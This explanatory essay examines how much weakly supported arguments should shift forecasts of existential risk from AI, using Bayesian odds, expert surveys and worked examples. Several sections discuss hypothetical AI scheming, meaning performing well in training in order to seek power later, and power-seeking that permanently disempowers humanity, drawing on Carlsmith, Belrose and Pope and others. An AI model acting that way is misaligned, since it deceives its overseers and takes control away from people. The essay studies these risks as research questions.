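# How much weight weakly supported arguments deserve in forecasts of advanced AI risk

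## What makes an argument about AI risk weakly supported?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. No such catastrophe has happened, and most of the systems that people fear might cause one do not exist yet, so forecasters cannot estimate the risk by counting past cases. They rely instead on arguments about what goals AI systems might acquire in training, how fast their abilities could grow, and whether anyone would notice a failure in time to correct it. Some of these arguments have a good deal of evidence behind them, and others have very little. People disagree about how far the poorly supported ones should move a forecast, which probably helps explain why informed people who have read the same arguments reach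 such different conclusions.

### What a forecast states

A usable forecast specifies an event, a deadline and a probability. Experts often leave out at least one of these. Harford (2026) recounts in *The problem with P(doom)* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe) that the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed this early in his research on forecasting. A pundit who warns that a country may soon face a currency crisis can hardly turn out wrong, because nobody has defined "crisis" or "soon". Warnings about AI can be vague in the same way. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", which gives no probability or date.

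Numerical forecasts may not be comparable, because they can differ in their deadlines and conditions. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he puts human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes his post, but the article's opening summary changes the deadline to "this decade", which would move it from 2036 to about 2030. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports two higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gives about 50% for extinction, with no deadline. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gives 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. His unconditional estimate could be far lower if he expects governments to step in.

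The choice of event matters at least as much. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (generalists with a record of high accuracy on short-range questions) how likely it is that an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert answered 62% and the median superforecaster 70%, though the two groups differ by roughly a factor of ten on existential risk. Fifty deaths is the toll of a bad industrial accident, whereas *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reserves "catastrophic" for harm on the scale of a tenth of the world's population, from which humanity could still recover, and "existential" for harm that would permanently keep humanity from its full potential. Estimates also depend on the deadline. According to Harford, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook,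 a project involving Tetlock in which AI systems make the forecasts, puts the chance that AI kills around a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050.

The usual source for the views of researchers at large is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research organisation AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its methods *FAQ*. Respondents answered the latest wave in December 2024, but the results came out only in September 2026. According to a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% (2,052) replied, and 1,580 remained after screening. The report puts the median answer to the general question about extinction or a comparable loss of human power at 10% and the mean at 18.3%. The mean is much higher because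 a minority gave very large figures.

The spread of answers is more informative than the median. In a December 2024 survey with the same median of 10%, a quarter of respondents answered 1% or lower and another quarter answered 25% or higher, according to the essayist Richard Hanania. Portfolio has a matching figure for three versions of the question combined, with 26% of respondents giving at least 25%. Answers in the 2023 wave were just as divided, and Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%.

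All of these numbers should be read with caution. The general question, in the 2023 wording that Kauk reproduces, is about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" and has no deadline. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), found that between 38% and 51% of the 2023 respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was worded. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented in the 2024 sample, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its list. The researchers who ran the survey also warn that it is uncertain how accurate expert opinion is on an unprecedented risk.

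### Priors, base rates and odds

Suppose a river has flooded a town in 5 of the past 100 years. The base rate of floods, meaning how often they have happened in the past, is 5% a year. A resident who knows nothing else may take 5% as her prior for next year, meaning the probability she holds before considering a further piece of evidence. If the town has just built a dam, her prior should be lower than the base rate. Odds express a probability as the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 5% becomes 0.05/0.95, or 1 to 19.

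Now she learns that heavy snow has fallen in the mountains, which has happened twice as often before flood years as before other years. That doubles the odds, to 2 to 19, and raises the probability from 5% to 2/21, about 9.5%. The snow is a modest argument for a flood, since it changes the forecast but doesn't come close to settling it. "Weight" will refer to the size of such a change.

The first difficulty in forecasting existential catastrophe from AI is finding a base rate. Humanity has survived every year so far, but advanced AI didn't exist in any of them. A forecaster who wants a base rate has to choose a wider class of events, such as the introduction of new technologies or the arrival of a more capable species, and these classes give very different rates. The prior therefore depends on an argument for choosing one class over another, and that argument may itself be weakly supported.

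### How an argument can be weak

An argument is weakly supported if there is little evidence for its premises, or if its premises, even if true, support the conclusion only slightly. An argument can have either fault without the other.

One argument for alarm is that an AI system able to redesign itself will go from human ability to something far beyond it within days, that nobody can find and repair a flaw in its goals in that time, and that a flaw in the first such system will therefore go uncorrected. The conclusion follows from the premises, but the first premise has very little evidence behind it. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* explains that one existing system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, can propose and test changes to itself, including changes that make it better at further modification. However, nobody has seen this process lead to runaway improvement within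 days, and an experiment showing that a system can improve itself is little evidence of whether runaway improvement would take days or decades.

An argument can also be weakly supported when its premise is well evidenced but does little to support its conclusion. One example is the argument that AI systems will end up destroying humanity because they become more capable every year. There is plenty of evidence that capabilities are rising, but they would also rise in a world where everything turned out well, so the trend does little to distinguish that world from one that ends in catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) identifies the missing step. Badly specified objectives, weak oversight and competitive deployment could cause severe harm, but someone who predicts an existential catastrophe still has to show how they would lead to a permanent endpoint despite safeguards and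 the remaining chances of recovery. Without that step, even a well-supported premise changes the forecast very little.

Analogies often have both problems. People sometimes argue that humans marginalized gorillas because humans were more intelligent, and that AI systems will become more intelligent than humans and so will marginalize humans. The strength of this argument depends on whether the two cases share the features that produced the first outcome. Humans design AI systems, select them for usefulness and test them before release, but gorillas did none of these things to humans. A defender can reply that this would not matter if the gap in ability were wide enough. That may be right, but the analogy does not support the reply, which needs separate evidence.

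An undefined concept can make an argument seem better supported than it is. For example, someone might argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive within twenty years, that AGI could overpower humanity, and that humanity will therefore face a system able to overpower it within twenty years. The first premise is easiest to accept if AGI means software that can do most office work, but the second requires a much more capable system. A reader can accept each premise under a different meaning of AGI, and so accept a conclusion that neither meaning supports.

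The survey data show that a forecast can depend heavily on how the outcome is defined. In the 2024 wave, Portfolio reports, researchers' 50% date was 2042 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2098 for the automation of every occupation. The two descriptions sound nearly equivalent, and the survey team could not fully explain the 56-year gap. In the 2023 wave the gap was more than 69 years, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

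### What weakness is not

A speculative argument depends on claims about systems or events that nobody has observed yet, but it can still be strong. An engineer who calculates that a planned bridge would collapse under ten times its rated load is making a strong argument about a bridge that does not exist, because she relies on well-tested physics. Arguments about future AI systems seldom have such a reliable theory behind them. Many are therefore both speculative and weak, though each has to be checked individually. An argument can also be weak without a speculative premise. The argument from rising capabilities is weak even though its premise is about systems that anyone can use today.

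Weakness is different from invalidity. An argument is invalid if its conclusion could be false even when all its premises are true. Suppose someone argues that any AI system that can copy itself across the internet is dangerous, that this system cannot copy itself, and that it is therefore not dangerous. This argument is invalid because the system might be dangerous in some other way. The argument about self-redesign is valid but still weak because of one of its premises. Plenty of useful evidence also falls short of logical proof, such as the snow in the mountains, which did not guarantee a flood.

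The last confusion, treating a weak argument for catastrophe as an argument that catastrophe is improbable, probably does the most harm in debates about AI. A person holding a lottery ticket with one chance in ten million has a very strong argument that her probability of winning is very low. Finding a flaw in the gorilla analogy doesn't give someone a similar argument against catastrophe. She goes back to the probability she would have held without the analogy, whatever that was. To go lower, she needs arguments for a low probability, and those can also be weak. For example, the argument that people feared earlier technologies and those fears proved unfounded is also an analogy, and it too depends on whether the cases are alike.

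### Which way the evidence points, and how much of it there is

In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished the balance of the evidence, meaning which way it points and how strongly, from the amount of evidence. A single number does not separate the two. New information can raise or lower a probability, but either way it adds to the amount of evidence. Keynes called this amount "weight", which is confusing because forecasters now mostly use the word for how far an argument moves a probability.

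In an interview that Harford cites, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called a figure of 10% "not unreasonable" and added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". He seems to have had in mind both where the evidence points and how little of it there is, which makes the two remarks compatible.

Suppose two coins come from a maker of trick coins who produces every degree of bias, from always heads to always tails, equally often. Nobody has tossed the first coin. Someone has tossed the second 1,000 times and counted 500 heads. For each coin, the probability of heads on the next toss is 50%. Now suppose each coin lands heads ten times in a row. The standard rule for updating the probability is to add one to the number of heads, add two to the number of tosses, and divide. This gives 11/12, or about 92%, for the first coin and 511/1,012, or about 50.5%, for the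 second. The original 50% estimate for the second coin was far more resilient, meaning that one would expect it to move little if more evidence came in.

Irving compares his estimate of the risk of extinction to a coin toss, according to the Czech site SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The comparison gives the estimate's probability, 50%, but not its resilience. We would need to look at his evidence to know which of the two coins his estimate resembles.

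Agreement between forecasters does not show that an argument is well supported. Kauk asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, a much narrower spread than among human researchers. But 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments and plausibly reflect an average of what people have written. If so, 241 similar answers may provide hardly more evidence than a few.

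A forecast that rests on few arguments is therefore less stable than one that rests on many good ones, but it isn't necessarily too high. One toss of the new coin will move the probability of heads from 50% to two thirds if it lands heads, or to one third if it lands tails. These results are equally likely, so the average probability after the toss is still 50%. The same is true of any coherent forecast, because a forecaster who expected future evidence to lower her probability on average would already have a reason to lower it today.

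A small probability estimate can be more likely to fall than to rise, even when the expected change is zero. For example, a forecaster whose estimate is 20% might think that further research has a 75% chance of lowering it to 5% and a 25% chance of raising it to 65%. Her estimate will probably fall, but its expected value is still 20% (0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 65%), so 20% is the right estimate for now. An observer who sees only that most such forecasts later fall might wrongly conclude that they were too high from the start.

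To show that a thinly supported forecast is too high, a critic must point to something other than its thin support, such as a flaw in the argument, a lower prior, or signs that people who make such arguments tend to err toward alarm. Thin support is just as much a problem for reassuring forecasts. A 0.1% forecast that rests on one comparison with earlier technologies may also have very little resilience, and a single well-supported argument for danger could multiply it many times over.

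## How can the strength of a single argument be judged?

A forecaster should multiply the odds of a claim by the argument's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The ratio was 2 for the resident who learned of heavy snow in the mountains, so she doubled her odds. This rule follows from the definition of conditional probability.

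Let H be the claim, E the evidence, and P(H | E) the probability of H given E. Then

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(not H | E) = P(E | not H) × P(not H) / P(E)

Dividing the first line by the second cancels P(E), the overall probability of seeing the evidence, which is often the hardest quantity to estimate. The result is the update rule in odds form:

odds after = likelihood ratio × odds before

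Forecasters often express the ratio in bits by taking its base-2 logarithm. One bit of evidence doubles the odds, and two bits quadruple them. Evidence against a claim has a ratio below 1, so a ratio of one half is one bit against the claim.

| Prior | Prior odds | After one bit for | After three bits for | After one bit against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 2.0% | 7.5% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 18.2% | 47.1% | 5.3% |
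| 50% | 1 to 1 | 66.7% | 88.9% | 33.3% |

Two people can therefore agree on how strong an argument is and still change their estimates by very different amounts. One bit of evidence moves someone who starts at 1% by a single percentage point and someone who starts at 50% by almost 17. If they still disagree as much as before, neither has necessarily misjudged the argument. Someone at 1% would need about 6.6 bits to reach even odds, which means evidence 99 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. Few arguments about the future of AI are nearly that strong.

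### Treating an argument as evidence

The resident observed the snow, but an argument may contain no new observation. A perfect reasoner would learn nothing from such an argument, because she would already have worked out everything that follows from what she knows. Real forecasters have not, so learning that someone can make a good case for a claim may reasonably change their minds. To express the argument's strength as a ratio, they have to estimate how likely someone would be to produce so good an argument if the claim were true, and how likely if it were false.

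Suppose a forecaster answers 0.8 and 0.4. The ratio is 2, which raises a prior of 10% to about 18%. She can't look these numbers up because nobody has kept a record of how often arguments of a given quality turn out to support true claims. The exercise is still useful because it makes her answer the second question. People who have just read a persuasive argument tend to notice how well it fits its conclusion, but seldom ask how easily someone could have made an equally persuasive case for the opposite.

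The strength of an argument depends on who was looking for it. Suppose that many capable people want the claim to be true, or make a living by arguing for it, and that they would find an argument this good with probability 0.7 even if the claim were false. The likelihood ratio falls to 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14 (a fifth of a bit), and the argument raises the 10% prior only to 11.3%. This calculation slightly understates the argument's strength, because a harder search should also make it easier to find a good argument for a true claim. If the harder search raised the 0.8 to 0.95, the ratio would be 1.36 and the forecast 13%, so the argument would still have lost more than half of its effect.

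Failure to find good arguments is also stronger evidence against a claim when the search was determined. If the searchers find none, the ratio is 0.2/0.3, and the same 10% prior drops to about 7%. A forecaster who reads only poor arguments for a claim should therefore find out whether anyone competent has tried to make better ones.

### Which arguments get found and spread

Forecasts of AI catastrophe may suffer from this kind of selection. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023), Nuño Sempere argues that a small, intelligent community has spent years producing convincing arguments about the dangers of advanced AI, while no community has put the same effort into arguments against. He quotes a colleague from his forecasting group, Samotsvety, who compares the situation to Christian apologetics. Far more people work full time defending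 Christian theology than attacking it, so even a fair-minded outsider will usually find that the defenders have an answer to everything.

The mechanism can operate even if everyone is honest. Someone who finds the case for AI risk absurd will probably work on something else rather than spend ten years refining her objections. If pressed for reasons, she will give a quick one, to which the people who stayed in the field have a good reply. Sempere's colleague suspects that her case might be much more competitive if she had worked on it for as long as they have worked on theirs. Sempere adds that advocates often win people over one at a time by answering each newcomer's objection, so nobody in the conversation ever weighs all the evidence for and against together.

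Sempere's colleague concludes only that the filter weakens the inference from "the arguments I have read favour this side" to "this side is right". Defenders of evolution also built up large collections of replies to creationists, and they were right. The same filter applies to new scientific theories when only a few enthusiasts believe them, whether or not those theories later succeed. Sempere still puts the risk of doom at around 10%, and he is criticising estimates such as 80% by 2070.

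Reassuring arguments also pass through filters, though different ones. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) notes that scepticism about the risk gets extensive media coverage, but that hardly any scholarly publications develop it rigorously. This partly supports Sempere, because it suggests that the best sceptical case is underdeveloped. It also means that a reassuring argument can reach a large audience without anyone having tested it. Considering motives doesn't help to decide between the sides. Companies that sell AI systems have an obvious interest in calming the public, but some of the critics the paper discusses claim that talk of extinction benefits the same companies by making their products look powerful and drawing attention away from present harms.

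People also choose which arguments to read by how comfortable they find them. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, admits that he resisted reading about the subject for some time, partly because he feared it would leave him with moral responsibilities he would rather avoid. Anyone who avoids alarming arguments for that reason will end up knowing mostly reassuring ones. The two camps are also less separate than the comparison with apologetics implies. AI Impacts, which ran the surveys of AI researchers, has published both a list of arguments for the risk and *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*.

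Sempere is probably right that people worried about AI have put more hours into long technical arguments, or at least had when he wrote. A forecaster who accepts this should reduce the ratio she gives to a polished argument for alarm and be slow to treat a weak reassuring argument as the best one available. But these adjustments apply mainly to arguments she can't assess herself, and they matter less the more of an argument she can check. A valid proof, for example, is still valid if a mathematician spent years searching for it because he badly wanted to believe the result.

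### Checking the argument itself

The first step in judging an argument is to write down its premises, which many arguments about AI leave implicit. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Katja Grace and Nathan Young, AI Impacts, August 2024) reduces each argument to a few numbered steps and lists counterarguments beside them. One of the ten runs roughly as follows: AI systems will become much better than humans at making decisions, so people will hand most decisions over to them. If AI systems make most decisions, humans will lose control of the future, and a future that humans don't control will probably be bad for them.

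Writing out the steps of an argument makes it easier to find the one its conclusion most depends on. Many people who doubt this argument would accept that AI systems will get better at decisions and that people will delegate to them. The difficult step is from delegation to loss of control. AI Impacts lists the objection that people already use software far superior to themselves without seeming to lose power over it, even when it makes many "decisions" on their behalf. An argument can also depend on an unstated premise. Sempere's example is a tax on the value of land, which economists have defended as distorting no decisions because nobody can produce more land. That defense leaves out how the tax office will measure the land's value, which may introduce inefficiency.

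The next step is to ask what we would observe if that premise were false. If delegation did not lead to loss of control, we would expect people to notice when an automated system served them badly, and to replace it or take the decision back. People often do this now, which counts against the premise, but only slightly. They could probably also do it in the early stages of a world that later lost control, while the systems were still easy to evaluate. An observation that is about equally likely in both worlds has a likelihood ratio close to 1, however often we make it.

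It is not obvious how to judge the strength of some arguments. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would kill everyone. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticizes them for neither laying out their premises cleanly nor offering a theory that data could refute. This criticism would be very serious if only the catastrophe itself could provide evidence for or against their thesis. But as the paper summarizes it, the thesis is that training methods resembling today's will produce AIs with preferences very different from ours. At least part of the argument is therefore open to evidence, because researchers can study what today's methods produce, although results from current systems may not carry over to much more capable ones.

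The last check is whether the argument still holds up against the best reply to it. Gowers describes big public controversies as having layers. The bottom layer is the arguments people think of first, the next is the common rejoinders, the one above that is the replies to those rejoinders, and so on. He finds it disheartening when people who deny climate change repeat a bottom-layer argument whose answer anyone could find in seconds, and he admits that his own arguments against AI risk were of this sort until recently. In a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky that he recorded in January 2025, his main argument started from the premise that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us.

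Someone who fears advanced AI could argue that a chess program will block an attack on its king whether or not it wants anything in the human sense, and that the fear requires only this kind of behaviour on a larger scale. The sceptic could answer that programmers gave the chess program its objective and confined it to a board, and that it isn't clear whether training a general-purpose system produces any stable objective. The two sides would then be disagreeing about what training does rather than about the word "want", and experiments could help settle that disagreement.

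A first-layer argument that includes no reply to the standard rejoinder should have a likelihood ratio close to 1, because everyone will think of it within minutes whether its conclusion is true or false. The argument may still be correct if the rejoinder is bad. The side with the last word doesn't necessarily have the better case, since it may only have had more people working on replies, which is Sempere's complaint.

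### A full example: counting the goals that fit the training

One of the most disputed arguments in the field is that most of the goals compatible with an AI's training would be bad. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines whether advanced AIs might perform well in training in order to gain power later, which he calls scheming. His basic reason for concern is that performing well in training may be a good way to gain power, whatever the AI wants the power for. If so, a very wide variety of goals would lead an AI to scheme and hence to perform well, whereas the goals that would produce good performance without scheming are much more specific.

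Carlsmith distinguishes two versions of the counting argument. In the strict version, more of the possible high-scoring systems are schemers than non-schemers, so, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer. He prefers a "hazy" version, in which there seem to be many ways for a system to end up scheming while still scoring well, so scheming deserves a substantial probability unless we have some reason to think that training avoids it. He concedes that this is "not especially principled". He estimates a probability of about 25% that scheming, which is distinct from existential catastrophe, would explain much of a system's good performance in training, assuming that developers use standard methods to train a goal-directed system that is somewhat more capable than humans and understands its own situation.

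*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) sets out to debunk the argument, beginning with a parody. A neural network "overfits" when it memorizes its training examples and fails on new ones. There are vastly more ways to overfit than to learn the real pattern, because an overfitting network can give any answer to questions it has not seen. By the strict version's logic, we should therefore expect networks to overfit.

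Belrose and Pope give the example of a network trained to add pairs of four-digit numbers. Its training set had only 992 of the 100 million possible pairs, and there are 19,999 possible sums. If training picked at random among all the functions that fit those 992 answers, the network would get an unseen problem right about once in 20,000 attempts. In fact, such networks learn to add. Belrose and Pope also cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately built networks that fit their training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data. These bad networks often lie close to the good ones that ordinary training produces. In both cases, many bad outcomes are possible, but ordinary training avoids them.

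Critics of counting arguments blame the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. The results depend on how we divide up the possibilities. The May 2026 post *Counting arguments in AI safety* illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random line across a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle with its corners on the circle. The probability is 1/3 if we pick the line's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we pick a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if we pick the line's midpoint at random within the circle. None of the three is the correct meaning of "random". Similarly, the share of possible AI goals that are bad depends on what we count, and nobody knows which way of counting matches what training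 does.

Evan Hubinger and other defenders argued in the comments under Belrose and Pope's essay that the parody counts the wrong things. Training adjusts a network's internal settings, and many more settings produce a simple function than a complicated one. If we count settings, we should expect networks to learn addition rather than overfit. A sceptical commenter asked what counting adds if simplicity explains the result. The reply was that, on any reasonable measure of simplicity, most of the goals that fit the training still differ from the intended one. The commenter answered that this reasoning also seems to rule out many things that work, such as assistants that follow instructions in languages in which they weren't trained to do so.

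Another reply seems stronger. Testing a network on new problems reveals overfitting, but a schemer would do well on those problems because doing well is part of its plan. The success of neural networks on unseen data is therefore good evidence that they don't overfit and much weaker evidence that they wouldn't scheme. The commenter who made this point accepted that it applies only to systems capable of such planning, and that counting arguments would provide negligible evidence if scheming were ruled out for other reasons.

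One can also defend the hazy version as an honest response to ignorance. Suppose an airport has a hundred flights to Spain and one to Iceland, and a traveller's suitcase is lost. Without knowing how bags get lost, she might reasonably guess Spain, because most flights go there. If she learns that last week's lost bag went to Iceland, she should trust this method less, but she doesn't yet have a better one, and she shouldn't become confident that her bag isn't in Spain. She needs information about how the airport handles luggage.

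A little information of that kind exists for AI training. In one experiment that came up in the discussion, researchers trained a system to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level, and it learned to go right instead. When they moved the coin in only a couple of percent of the training games, the problem went away. Training can therefore instil the wrong goal, but a small change in the data can be enough to correct it, at least in a simple system that isn't trying to deceive anyone. Carlsmith himself warns that arguments from the number of possible goals can go wrong by neglecting how strongly training selects among them. He thinks that the extra reasoning a schemer needs might hurt its performance, and that developers could deliberately strengthen this effect.

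The conclusion depends on the premise that training does not strongly favour the goals developers intend, and counting possible bad goals can't establish that premise. The number of such goals is the same whether or not training tends to produce schemers, so the count has a likelihood ratio of about 1 between those two possibilities. It is more useful when a forecaster is choosing her prior. Someone who assumed that scheming would require a bizarre coincidence learns that many different goals could lead to it, and has less reason to start from a tiny probability. *Counting arguments in AI safety* takes a similar position, that such arguments provide some evidence, but less the further they are from how developers train these systems.

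Belrose and Pope go much further and conclude that the probability of scheming emerging spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. If this answers roughly the same question as Carlsmith's 25%, the two estimates are more than eight bits apart. Refuting the counting argument would not by itself close that gap, because a forecaster would also need positive evidence that training disfavours schemers. Belrose and Pope offer some, but only briefly. For example, neural networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply on a subtle cue. Their objection defeats the strict version of the counting argument and leaves the hazy version with a modest role in setting the prior.

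### What readers find compelling

Few people will examine an argument at this length, and the responses to AI Impacts' ten arguments suggest that immediate impressions are not a good guide to an argument's strength. The arguments range from badly aligned AI agents and the comparison of AI with a second species to dangerous tools, competition between AI systems, and the fact that experts are worried. Grace and Young invited readers to vote on how compelling they found each one.

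The word "compelling" was ambiguous. One reader complained that the poll did not distinguish between showing that an existential catastrophe is possible and showing that it is likely, and said he had often voted no because he took it to mean likely. An argument that triples a forecast from 1% to 3% is strong, even though the catastrophe remains very improbable. The argument from expert opinion isn't meant to persuade anyone that catastrophe is likely, and could hardly do so, since it cites median estimates of between 0.4% and 5%.

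Another misunderstanding arose when the list appeared on the forum LessWrong. One reader thought he was being asked how many percentage points each argument had moved him, but the person who posted the poll meant to ask what probability a reader would give after seeing only that argument. Neither answer is a likelihood ratio, because both depend on the reader's prior. Participants in the discussion considered asking for ratios directly, but one objected that the ratios of the ten arguments are not independent, which matters for anyone who wants to combine several arguments.

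Grace and Young then tested the arguments on the American public. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024) describes four small polls of about 570 people in total. Participants estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one argument, and then estimated it again. In the main poll, 20% of participants raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and the rest did not change it. The average rose by about 1.3%. If that means percentage points, the same rise for a person starting at the group's average of 24% multiplies the odds by about 1.07, or a tenth of a bit.

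How the arguments were presented affected people's responses more than their content did. In the first poll, which listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimate, often while saying they found the argument fairly compelling, and only 7 raised it. One participant rated an argument four out of five and cut his estimate from 26% to zero. Grace and Young also included a control. They introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it claimed only that AI could contribute a lot to music production. It ranked third from last at raising people's estimates and third from the top for how compelling people found it.

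Of the ten arguments, the argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates, and LessWrong readers had also rated it the least compelling. The public may have responded this way because many participants had started above the 5% that the argument quoted, which gave them a reason to lower their estimates. Some LessWrong readers doubted that AI researchers have any special skill at forecasting, and others pointed out that readers could directly examine the experts' reasons for worrying. The experts' agreement adds less for someone who has already done that than for someone hearing about the risk for the first time.

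## Does a long chain of uncertain steps make a forecast weak?

An argument is conjunctive if its conclusion depends on several premises all being true. People often distrust forecasts of AI catastrophe because they rest on conjunctive arguments with uncertain premises. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is the standard example. It splits the fear of losing control of AI into six premises, estimates a probability for each, and multiplies the probabilities together.

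### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith discusses AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans, and they understand what they would gain by having power over people. His premises are about what will happen by 2070.

| Premise | Probability if all earlier premises hold | Probability that all premises so far hold |
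|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
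| 5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith includes the sixth premise because he defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to civilization, and a future run by AI systems could conceivably be good. If permanent disempowerment counts as an existential catastrophe by definition, the first five premises together give a probability of 5.4%.

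In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, apparently without publishing new figures for the premises. The revision amounts to about one bit of evidence, and modest increases in a few premises could produce it. For example, raising the third, fourth and fifth premises to 50%, 75% and 55% would give 10.2%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He admits that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

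### Why each figure must be conditional

Carlsmith's 40% for the fifth premise is not his probability that AI systems will disempower humanity. It is the probability he would give if he learned that the first four premises were true, and so that AI systems had already done damage equal to about six Hurricane Katrinas by seeking power. The calculation uses the rule

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

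once for each new premise. This rule holds for any events, whether or not they are related, so the multiplication itself is sound. Errors come in when a forecaster uses some other number in place of the conditional one.

Suppose she gives each premise the probability it has today, without assuming that the earlier premises are true. If no premise can come true without the ones before it, these are the probabilities in the right-hand column of the table. Multiplying them gives about 1 in 38,000, because her doubt about whether anyone will build such systems enters the product six times.

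When a forecaster multiplies the probabilities of several premises, each probability needs to assume that the earlier premises have come true. Few people would ignore this entirely, but Carlsmith warns that forecasters can find it hard to imagine fully that the earlier premises have come true. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if five safeguards all fail. Each safeguard has a 10% chance of failing if institutions are competent and a 90% chance if they are incompetent. A forecaster who thinks the two equally likely will give each safeguard, taken alone, a 50% chance of failing. Multiplying 50% five times gives 3%, but the right answer is about 30%, because once the first safeguard has failed, the institutions are probably incompetent. The second safeguard then has an 82% chance of failing, and if it fails too, the third has an 89% chance.

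The later conditions in Carlsmith's chain are also hard to picture. Participants at a workshop on the argument pointed out that the third premise could be true in several very different worlds. In some, careful developers have already deployed safe systems that can help with defence. In others, early accidents have provoked a strong response, or dangerous systems appear too suddenly for anyone to respond. The probability of the fourth premise has to be an average over all these worlds, weighted by how probable each one is.

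### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks people often misuse chains like this. In remarks reposted as *the multiple stage fallacy*, he describes someone who breaks an arbitrary event into apparent stages, gives each a probability and multiplies the probabilities to get a small number. His example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who listed six things Donald Trump had to do to win the Republican nomination. At 50% each, Trump's chance was about 1.6%.

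Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* concedes that a low forecast may have been reasonable, since Trump's nomination surprised many people. The error was more likely in the probabilities Silver gave the later stages. They implied that Trump would still have only a 25% chance of the nomination after getting through four of the six stages, but by then he would have shown that he was much stronger than Silver had assumed.

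Yudkowsky also objects that people prefer middling probabilities. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman 2016) quotes him as saying that a long enough list of stages can therefore drive the apparent probability of anything down to zero, and that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to lengthen the list. Carlsmith's six probabilities multiply to about 5%, the same as six steps at about 61% each. If someone split each premise in two and gave every step about 61%, the forecast would fall to 0.26%, although nothing about the world had changed. To keep it at 5%, they would have to give each of the twelve steps about 78%.

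Kaufman replied to Yudkowsky, whose worst example of the fallacy was Kaufman's list of the things that must go right for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) to work. He agrees that people can misuse the method. But if a catastrophe requires six things to happen, stating the argument in fewer steps doesn't remove any of them. Carlsmith points out that using very few premises, or forecasting the conclusion directly, can hide how much an argument assumes. Someone who says in one step that AI will probably take over may not have considered whether people would respond once it had caused a trillion dollars of damage.

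Carlsmith restated the argument with three premises instead of six to check whether the number of stages had affected his answer. He gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and the product was again about 5%. He also rewrote it as an argument that humanity will be fine, and got about 95%. He doubts that these checks removed much of the bias, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

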